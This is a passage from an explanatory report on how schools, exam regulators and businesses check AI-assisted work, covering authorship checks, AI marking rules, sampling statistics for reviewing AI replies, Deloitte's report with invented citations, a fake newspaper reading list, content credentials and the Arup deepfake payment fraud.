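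JCQ also leaves teachers to decide how much help is too much. In another of its cases, an art student researched in her own language and translated her notes into English with DeepL, an AI tool, without acknowledging it. She received no marks for the component, partly because it was unclear which ideas were hers. A detector could not have resolved this, because it could only have shown that she used AI, which nobody disputed.

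### Drafts and document histories

Teachers can also look at how a piece of work developed. JCQ suggests that they examine intermediate stages to see whether each follows naturally from the last, and have students do enough of the work in class for the teacher to authenticate the rest. A student who uses AI as a source must acknowledge it and hand in a copy of the questions and the AI's answers.

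Word processors such as Google Docs record every change and its time. In that record, an essay written over two weeks, with false starts and deleted paragraphs, looks quite different from one pasted in all at once. Unlike a detector score, the record is evidence the student can show and explain. Karr and colleagues recommend that no institution act on a detector's flag without this evidence.

A document's edit history shows how the text was typed, but not whether the student came up with it. A student can retype a chatbot's essay over several evenings, or ask the chatbot for a rough draft first and a better one later. An honest student who writes in one program and pastes into another has an edit history that looks suspicious. Checking the history works best where faking it would take nearly as much effort as doing the work, and a long project with regular meetings comes closer to that than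 a 500-word answer.

A teacher with 120 students can't replay 120 document histories, so most teachers will check one only when something else has made them suspicious.

### Asking the student about it

A conversation is harder to fake. JCQ suggests a short discussion to find out whether a student understands her coursework. Universities can go further and give marks for the discussion. The University of Sydney's *Sydney Assessment Framework* includes oral exams and "interactive orals", in which students apply what they have learned to a realistic scenario. It also lets a course pair an open task with a supervised one, so a student might prepare a presentation with any AI she likes and then answer questions about it in person.

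In an oral exam, the examiner can follow up a student's vague answer, ask why she rejected another interpretation, or change a number in her calculation and ask what happens. Her answers show what she understands, but they don't strictly test who wrote the text, because she could have a chatbot write her essay, study it carefully and defend it well. She would then arguably have met the aim of a course on the causes of the First World War, but not the aim of a writing course.

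The main drawback of oral exams is the time they take. Examining 300 students for fifteen minutes each takes 75 hours, or two weeks' full-time work for one examiner, not counting any discussion of marks. Examiners also can't mark anonymously, and they may underrate a student who is nervous or speaking in a second language. Early AI detectors treated some of these same students unfairly. Several short conversations during a course would probably be fairer than one decisive exam, but would take even more time.

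### Supervised assessment

The most direct way to know who did a piece of work is to watch the student do it. JCQ expects advances in AI to make no difference to supervised exams, as long as students can't access AI tools. In one of its cases, a GCSE examiner noticed American spellings and unusually sophisticated ideas in a religious studies paper. An investigation found that nobody had disabled internet access on the student's word processor. The student denied using AI but lost the marks.

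Australian universities have gone furthest in redesigning assessment around this idea. Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) wrote *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* as guidance for Australia's higher-education regulator, TEQSA. They call detecting AI use with certainty "all but impossible" and advise universities to focus on new assessments instead. They also note that a rule allowing some AI use generally can't stop a student from using it for the whole task.

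The guidance, which isn't binding, describes three ways to make sure that graduates have learned what their degree claims:

- **Across the degree.** Teaching teams place a small number of supervised tasks at key points, each covering skills from several units. This takes a lot of coordination and suits a fixed programme such as medicine better than one in which students choose freely.
- **In every unit.** Each unit has at least one secure task that students have to pass. Universities can introduce this quickly, but it depends on dozens of coordinators each being able to secure their own task.
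- **A mixture.** Some parts of the degree share supervised tasks, and others keep their own.

Lodge and colleagues warn in their guidance that universities may go back to timed exams, which are familiar and easy to secure but test a narrow range of skills. They expect heavier use of exams to worsen existing inequities. They also doubt whether degrees taught and assessed entirely online can still show that students have learned. Staff have to judge which skills a graduate must demonstrate in person and whether the results from different tasks together justify awarding a degree.

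The University of Sydney has adopted a "two-lane approach" to assessment, which it announced for the second half of 2025 (University of Sydney, 2024). Secure assessments take place in person under supervision, usually without AI. In open assessments, students may use whatever tools they like, and staff can't ban or restrict AI, which at least avoids a rule they couldn't enforce.

Even in-person assessments are hard to secure, because supervisors now have to think about smart glasses, rings and earpieces. In 2024, Sydney's students sat about 220,000 formal exams and 67,000 tests during term, compared with more than 2.2 million assessment submissions in all. Supervising everything would be very expensive, which is one reason the university wants to plan secure assessments for whole degrees.

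Arguments about authorship continue under this division. Students have to acknowledge AI use in open work, and failing to can be misconduct. According to the University of Sydney's *Using artificial intelligence tools responsibly*, staff who suspect undeclared use may run Turnitin's detector, though its score can't be the only evidence. So the university still has to judge whether students are honest about using AI in open work, even though it no longer polices the use itself. Examiners also decide whether a secure task allows AI, and an educational designer and the course coordinator assign existing tasks to lanes.

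Open work can also count towards the final mark. A written final exam at Sydney is worth between 30% and 60% of a unit, so two students with the same overall mark may differ a lot in what they can do alone. An employer who cares about unaided skill would learn more from the secure results.

### When AI does the marking

In England, AI can't be the sole marker of work that counts towards a regulated qualification. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that Ofqual, the exams regulator, defines an assessor as "a person". JCQ lets schools decide whether teachers may use AI to help mark coursework. If teachers use it, a person must still read all the work, decide the mark regardless of what the AI suggested, and take responsibility for it.

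This rule lets teachers save very little time. It also encourages automation bias, and a teacher who guards against that by writing down her own mark first saves no work.

Ofqual (2026) considers AI "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking" but promising for training markers and checking their work. As at the Nairobi clinics, a person would do the job and the AI would look for mistakes. If an examiner gave an essay 9 out of 20 and the AI gave it 14, a senior examiner could read it again. An AI that was often wrong would waste some of the senior examiner's time but wouldn't change a mark by itself.

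Studies of how closely AI agrees with human markers give mixed results, partly because some work is much easier to mark. Owen Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on schoolchildren's short answers in science and history. On kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored 0.70 against human marks, close to the 0.75 between human markers. In a study of three master's-level exams, Jonas Flodén (2025) found that ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 gave the same grade as the teacher only 30% of the time and an adjacent grade 45% of the time. It did worse on questions tied closely to the lectures and tended not to give very high or very low scores. OpenAI has since replaced the models used in both studies, and current ones may agree with human markers more closely.

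Even close agreement with examiners would not be enough, according to Williamson (2026) in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, because a system can agree with them for the wrong reasons. If stronger students usually write longer answers, an AI that mostly rewarded length would match the examiners quite well until students found out and began padding their answers. Williamson also notes that a language model may give the same answer different marks on different occasions, and that some studies have found AI marking less accurate for some demographic groups than others. An exam board would need evidence for the particular qualification, its questions and the students who take it.

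Williamson suggests that if AI did become the main marker, people could mark every answer a second time, mark a sample, or only watch the statistics. Marking everything again would give up the savings. Marking a sample would reveal whether the AI was generally too harsh, but it wouldn't protect a student whose answer wasn't in the sample.

Feedback on practice work raises fewer legal questions, and teachers have more freedom to use AI for it. They still need to check that the comments are correct, because a student who doesn't understand the subject can't easily spot mistakes in them. They also have to judge whether the feedback suits the student. Sturgill (2026) points out in *The Human in the Loop* that AI feedback may discourage a student or miss cultural differences, and that an instructor should at least know enough to explain a score. By her account, Anthropic's usage policy requires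 a qualified professional to review Claude's output in standardised testing and certification exams, but doesn't list classroom teaching as a high-risk use.

### Which checks are likely to last

A university that wants to know whether a student can diagnose a patient or write an argument alone will still have to watch her do it when AI can do both perfectly. It will need to watch more closely, because her teacher will no longer be able to spot AI work by its odd references or American spellings. Supervision would become unnecessary only for skills where nobody cares any longer whether people can manage unaided, as has more or less happened with long division in most university courses.

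England also faces pressure for more checking. Dyson (2026) reports in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* that Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, promised "far, far more scrutiny" of plans for written coursework in reformed qualifications. The future of detectors is less certain. They could remain useful for spotting careless copying, but determined cheats can already get past them, and universities that hold enough secure assessments in person will have less need to catch those students.

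Checking AI feedback for mistakes is much more likely to be temporary. If AI comments on practice essays became as accurate as a good teacher's, having teachers read them all before students do would delay the feedback and improve it little. A mistake in one of these comments also rarely does lasting harm. Teachers might still want to read them to find out what the class has misunderstood.

Marking for qualifications is somewhere in between. Ofqual's objection is partly about accuracy, and it qualified "nowhere near ready" with "for the moment". Williamson accepts principled arguments for AI marking under the right conditions. But Bauckham told MPs that students should be able to ask why they received a mark, and that appeals to a human reviewer would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to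 cheat* (2026). A student could want to appeal even if the AI almost never made a mistake. The exam board would need experienced examiners to hear the appeal, and Williamson warns that examiners may lose their expertise if they stop marking.

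## How businesses review and authenticate AI output

Outside regulated work such as exams and court filings, businesses can largely decide how much AI output their staff check. They can review everything, only the riskiest work, a sample, or only what the software flags, and many combine these methods. They also have to authenticate some of what they receive, because a photo or a payment request may not come from the person it seems to come from.

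### Choosing what to read

Some firms review all AI output. IT Brew's *What makes a good human in the loop?* describes a cloud consultancy, Innovative Solutions, that uses an AI tool to draft documents setting out what a client's project will include. The tool learns from past projects, but clients' needs change, so a salesperson who knows the job must approve every draft. At Billups, an outdoor advertising company, a specialist checks the billboard mock-ups that an AI tool produces. Billups' staff would recognize errors that the tool would miss, such as a Nike advert placed in a setting that had nothing to do with sport.

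Full review suits this work because the reviewer has information about the client that the tool lacks. It works much less well for a support desk with 10,000 replies a month. Aron Lindberg, who studies information systems at the Stevens Institute of Technology, told IT Brew that a person placed at the end of a highly automated process can be there "pro forma". He thinks reviewers need tools that let them inspect how the system reached its result.

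Other firms sort the work by risk. Dan Leiva, the adviser who called "human-in-the-loop" a meaningless phrase, told TechTarget that he divides decisions into three classes. An AI agent can make clear-cut decisions alone, such as how to route a parcel. When a decision needs judgement, such as an unusual return or a late fee disputed at the support desk, the agent flags it for a person to review. A person must make any decision that raises a legal, regulatory or ethical question.

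Sorting saves a lot of reading, but Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can do it neatly in advance. A firm that reads only what the software flags also needs to check a random sample of the rest, or it won't learn what the software missed.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the support desk sends 10,000 AI-written replies in a month. An employee properly verifies 200 of them, chosen at random, and finds nothing wrong. That is good news, but it doesn't mean that all the replies are right. If the true error rate is p, the chance that 200 random replies are all correct is

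(1 − p)²⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. The desk can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1.5%, but a rate just under that would still mean about 150 wrong replies in the month. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. If a random sample of n outputs contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly

3 ÷ n

To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the desk would have to verify about 3,000 replies without finding a mistake.

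The rule assumes that the employee notices every error in the replies she reads. If she catches only 40% of errors, finding none in a sample of 200 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3.75%, or 375 wrong replies. The desk may therefore learn more from checking a few replies thoroughly against official sources than from reading a larger number quickly.

An overall sample also provides little information about rare but serious cases. If 500 of the 10,000 replies concern visas, a random sample of 200 will include only about ten of them. Even if all ten are correct, the error rate for visa replies could still be as high as 26%. The desk would do better to sample visa replies separately and at a higher rate, which combines sampling with sorting by risk.

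As with exam marking, even a well-designed sample can only help a manager decide whether to fix the system or bring back full review. It doesn't correct a wrong reply sent to a student if that reply wasn't sampled.

### What companies report

McKinsey's *The state of AI* has the best figures on how much generative AI output firms review, but they are already old. They come from a survey of 1,491 people in 101 countries that McKinsey ran in July 2024. Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said employees reviewed all of its output before use, and a similar share said employees checked 20% or less. Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to report full review. Large companies were managing more AI risks than small ones but were no more likely to be working on accuracy.

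*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's latest survey, of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. It compares "high performers" with all other respondents. High performers credit AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and say it has brought significant value. They were more likely to say that their organisation had determined how and when AI outputs need a human in the loop. That fits the case for choosing what to review, but it is weak evidence that doing so increases profit. There were only 92 high performers, they assessed their own results, and a company that is doing well with AI can more easily afford careful procedures.

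Companies are adopting AI agents faster than they are setting up ways to oversee them. In the same survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Only 21% said their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents, while 23% said it used agents at least moderately and 74% expected it to within two years. In interviews, some people leading AI work said they had discovered models running without formal oversight, and one found that the company had no clear list of the AI tools it was using.

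McKinsey and Deloitte both sell advice on adopting and governing AI, so they benefit when executives conclude that their companies are behind. Survey respondents also have reasons to overstate or understate what their companies do. They can interpret "mature" in many ways, and someone who reports that staff review everything may be describing company policy rather than what staff actually do. Neither consultancy measured how many errors the reviewers caught.

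The MIT study *Humans in the Loop* (April 2026) closely examines more than twenty companies in health care and life sciences, retail, finance and property, and manufacturing. It can't show how common any practice is, but it explains what the companies wanted from generative AI. Some used it to speed up simple tasks that were holding up more valuable work. Others used it to predict what specialists in other departments would say, so that staff didn't have to consult them, or to help beginners do complex work in an unfamiliar field.

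Who checks the output differs across these uses. An experienced employee who uses AI for her own routine work can usually judge the result. If AI does a specialist's work, the specialist who would have noticed a mistake may never see the document. A beginner using AI for work beyond her experience is poorly equipped to review the output. The study found that employees were increasingly supervising a process instead of carrying it out, and that the new jobs ranged from tedious reading to skilled troubleshooting. Companies used the same kind of technology in quite different ways, so managers have some control over which of these jobs they create.

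### The report Deloitte had to correct

In December 2024, an Australian government department hired Deloitte to examine the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The work cost A$440,000 (about US$290,000), and the department published the final report in July 2025.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that something was wrong with the report and alerted the media, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). On 22 August, a journalist sent a list of suspected errors to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which later released the correspondence. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, but she confirmed that neither existed. An article by Carolyn Adams didn't seem to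 exist either. The report gave a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title and used it to support a point about software design, though Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. It also included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

According to the department, Deloitte apologised at once but described the problem as poorly transcribed references. On 2 September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that generative AI had probably contributed. Staff had used it to summarise a legal case for formatting and to complete and format citations. The client had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, but said nobody had told it that AI had caused the errors. Deloitte acknowledged that it hadn't followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

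The department demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee. Deloitte agreed to repay it, Tangermann reports in Futurism, citing the *Guardian*. Some headlines wrongly suggested that Deloitte had returned the whole fee.

Deloitte's Chief Risk Officer directed a new review of the documents, and the department published the corrected version in early October. Deloitte had fixed the references, rewritten the summary of the court case, and added a note about AI to the methods section. As Deloitte described it to the department, the note covered the approved work on computer code, not the formatting that had caused the trouble. Deloitte said its findings and recommendations were unaffected.

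The new version removed more than a dozen fictitious references, according to NDTV, but Rudge still wasn't satisfied. He complained that Deloitte had replaced single invented sources with five or more real ones. This is a serious complaint because if someone keeps a claim after learning that its source never existed, then finds new sources for it, the claim probably wasn't based on the evidence in the first place.

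The case also shows how sorting by risk can fail. The department was paying for independent advice backed by evidence, and readers needed the citations to check that evidence. Yet many firms would class citation formatting as too low-risk to review because it looks like clerical work. As with invented court cases, a program that looked up titles could have caught the nonexistent books but not the misuse of Carney's article.

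### A reading list that nobody checked

On 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, 10 of which didn't exist. The list credited real authors with invented titles, such as Isabel Allende with a novel called *Tidewater Dreams*. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried the same material.

The newspapers got the list from King Features, a company that supplies ready-made content, and King Features got it from a freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia. He admitted he had used AI and hadn't checked its output. The *Sun-Times* said its newsroom had neither created nor approved the supplement. King Features stopped working with him, and the newspaper said it would identify outside material more clearly and tighten its rules on overseeing it.

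Looking up 15 titles would have taken a few minutes, but everyone could assume that somebody else had done it. Readers trust a newspaper to have editors, the newspaper trusted its supplier, and the supplier trusted its writer. People who hold the false-assurance view usually worry about a reviewer who misses errors, but in this case the belief that a reviewer existed was enough to get the list into print. A newspaper that buys content could ask its supplier who checked the facts and how, and check a few itself.

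### Firms that changed how much they review

Cognizant, a large technology services company, is reducing human review of its internal AI agents. Babak Hodjat, its chief AI officer, told TechTarget that people must sign off on agents' transactions where legal, regulatory or ethical criteria require it. As the company trusts the agents more, it is letting them make more decisions alone. The system refers a transaction to a person when it falls outside the agent's remit or looks out of place, and often another agent makes that judgement.

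Hodjat attributes the change to growing trust and a wish to delegate more. He gives no error rates, and his company sells AI services. Trust alone is also a poor guide, because a reviewer who misses silent errors will come to trust a system that makes them. Cognizant could test whether its trust is justified by having people verify a random sample of the transactions that no agent flagged. At the software company, by contrast, human review of code shrank because reviewers no longer had time to check all the output, and nobody there seems to have chosen this reduction.

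Deloitte's corrected report is a documented case of a firm restoring human checks at a client's insistence, although only for one project. After receiving a journalist's questions, the client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, insisted on a full check of every reference and a senior person's personal assurance that somebody had verified the report. The department then asked for money back and for a public statement of how Deloitte had checked the citations. The letters don't show whether Deloitte now checks its other reports in the same way.

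Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made a better-known but less relevant reversal. In 2024, it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The following year, its chief executive said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. The hiring gave customers someone to talk to but didn't necessarily mean that anyone was reviewing the assistant's replies.

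### Recording where a file came from

Review can't tell a business who made a picture. For that, a growing number of camera makers, software companies and publishers use content credentials, which follow a technical standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Credentials work roughly as follows:

1. A camera or program attaches a record to the file, stating, for example, which device took the picture, when, and whether AI generated any of it.
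2. It calculates a short fingerprint from the file's contents and includes the fingerprint in the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key, and a certificate links that key to a known company or device.
4. Someone who receives the file uses software to check the signature and calculate the fingerprint again.

If anyone alters the picture without recording the change, the fingerprints won't match. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed record, so a newspaper might see that an agency's photographer took a picture at noon and a picture editor cropped it an hour later.

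Credentials can't show that the content is true. A photographer can take a properly signed picture of a staged scene. A university could sign a leaflet containing a wrong visa deadline. The credentials would correctly show that AI had written the leaflet and that the university had issued it, so readers would know whom to complain to.

A missing record proves little, because many websites remove it when people upload files, and a screenshot doesn't keep it. Buscaglia's list would have lost any credentials as soon as he pasted the text into a new document. The signature's reliability also depends on the device that makes it. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its authentication service after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could be made to sign an image it hadn't taken.

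Credentials are therefore most useful to an honest source that wants to prove a file is its own. They are much less useful for catching a dishonest source, which can leave them out, unless the business refuses unsigned files. A news agency might be able to require signed files from its own photographers, but an insurer that receives claims photographs from thousands of customers' phones would have to turn away many honest people.

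### Confirming a payment by a second channel

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people). The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

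The employee did try, in a sense, to authenticate the request, and the video call seemed to confirm it, but the same criminals controlled both the call and the message. A second channel helps only if the person making the request didn't choose it. Some firms therefore tell staff to end the call and ring the supposed sender on a number the company already has. Staff make the same check when a supplier announces a new bank account, and these firms often require a second employee to approve large payments.

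Confirming large payments with a call costs little compared with the losses it can prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company confirms 500 large payments a month, each call takes five minutes, and staff time costs £30 an hour. The calls would cost £1,250 a month, or £15,000 a year. They would pay for themselves even if they prevented only one fraud the size of Arup's every thousand years.

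It also doesn't depend on anyone's ability to recognise a fake, so better deepfakes don't weaken it much. Most review of AI output, by contrast, gets harder as the mistakes become more convincing. Software could make the call, or replace it with a signed approval from the chief financial officer's own device, but someone with authority over the money would still have to confirm that they wanted it sent.

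The callback rule fails when staff feel unable to use it. A junior employee may hesitate to hang up on someone who looks like the chief financial officer and says the matter is urgent and secret, so senior managers need to tell staff in advance that they expect to be called back. A company that confirms only large payments also has to watch the total going to each new account, because a fraudster can avoid the check by asking for several small payments.
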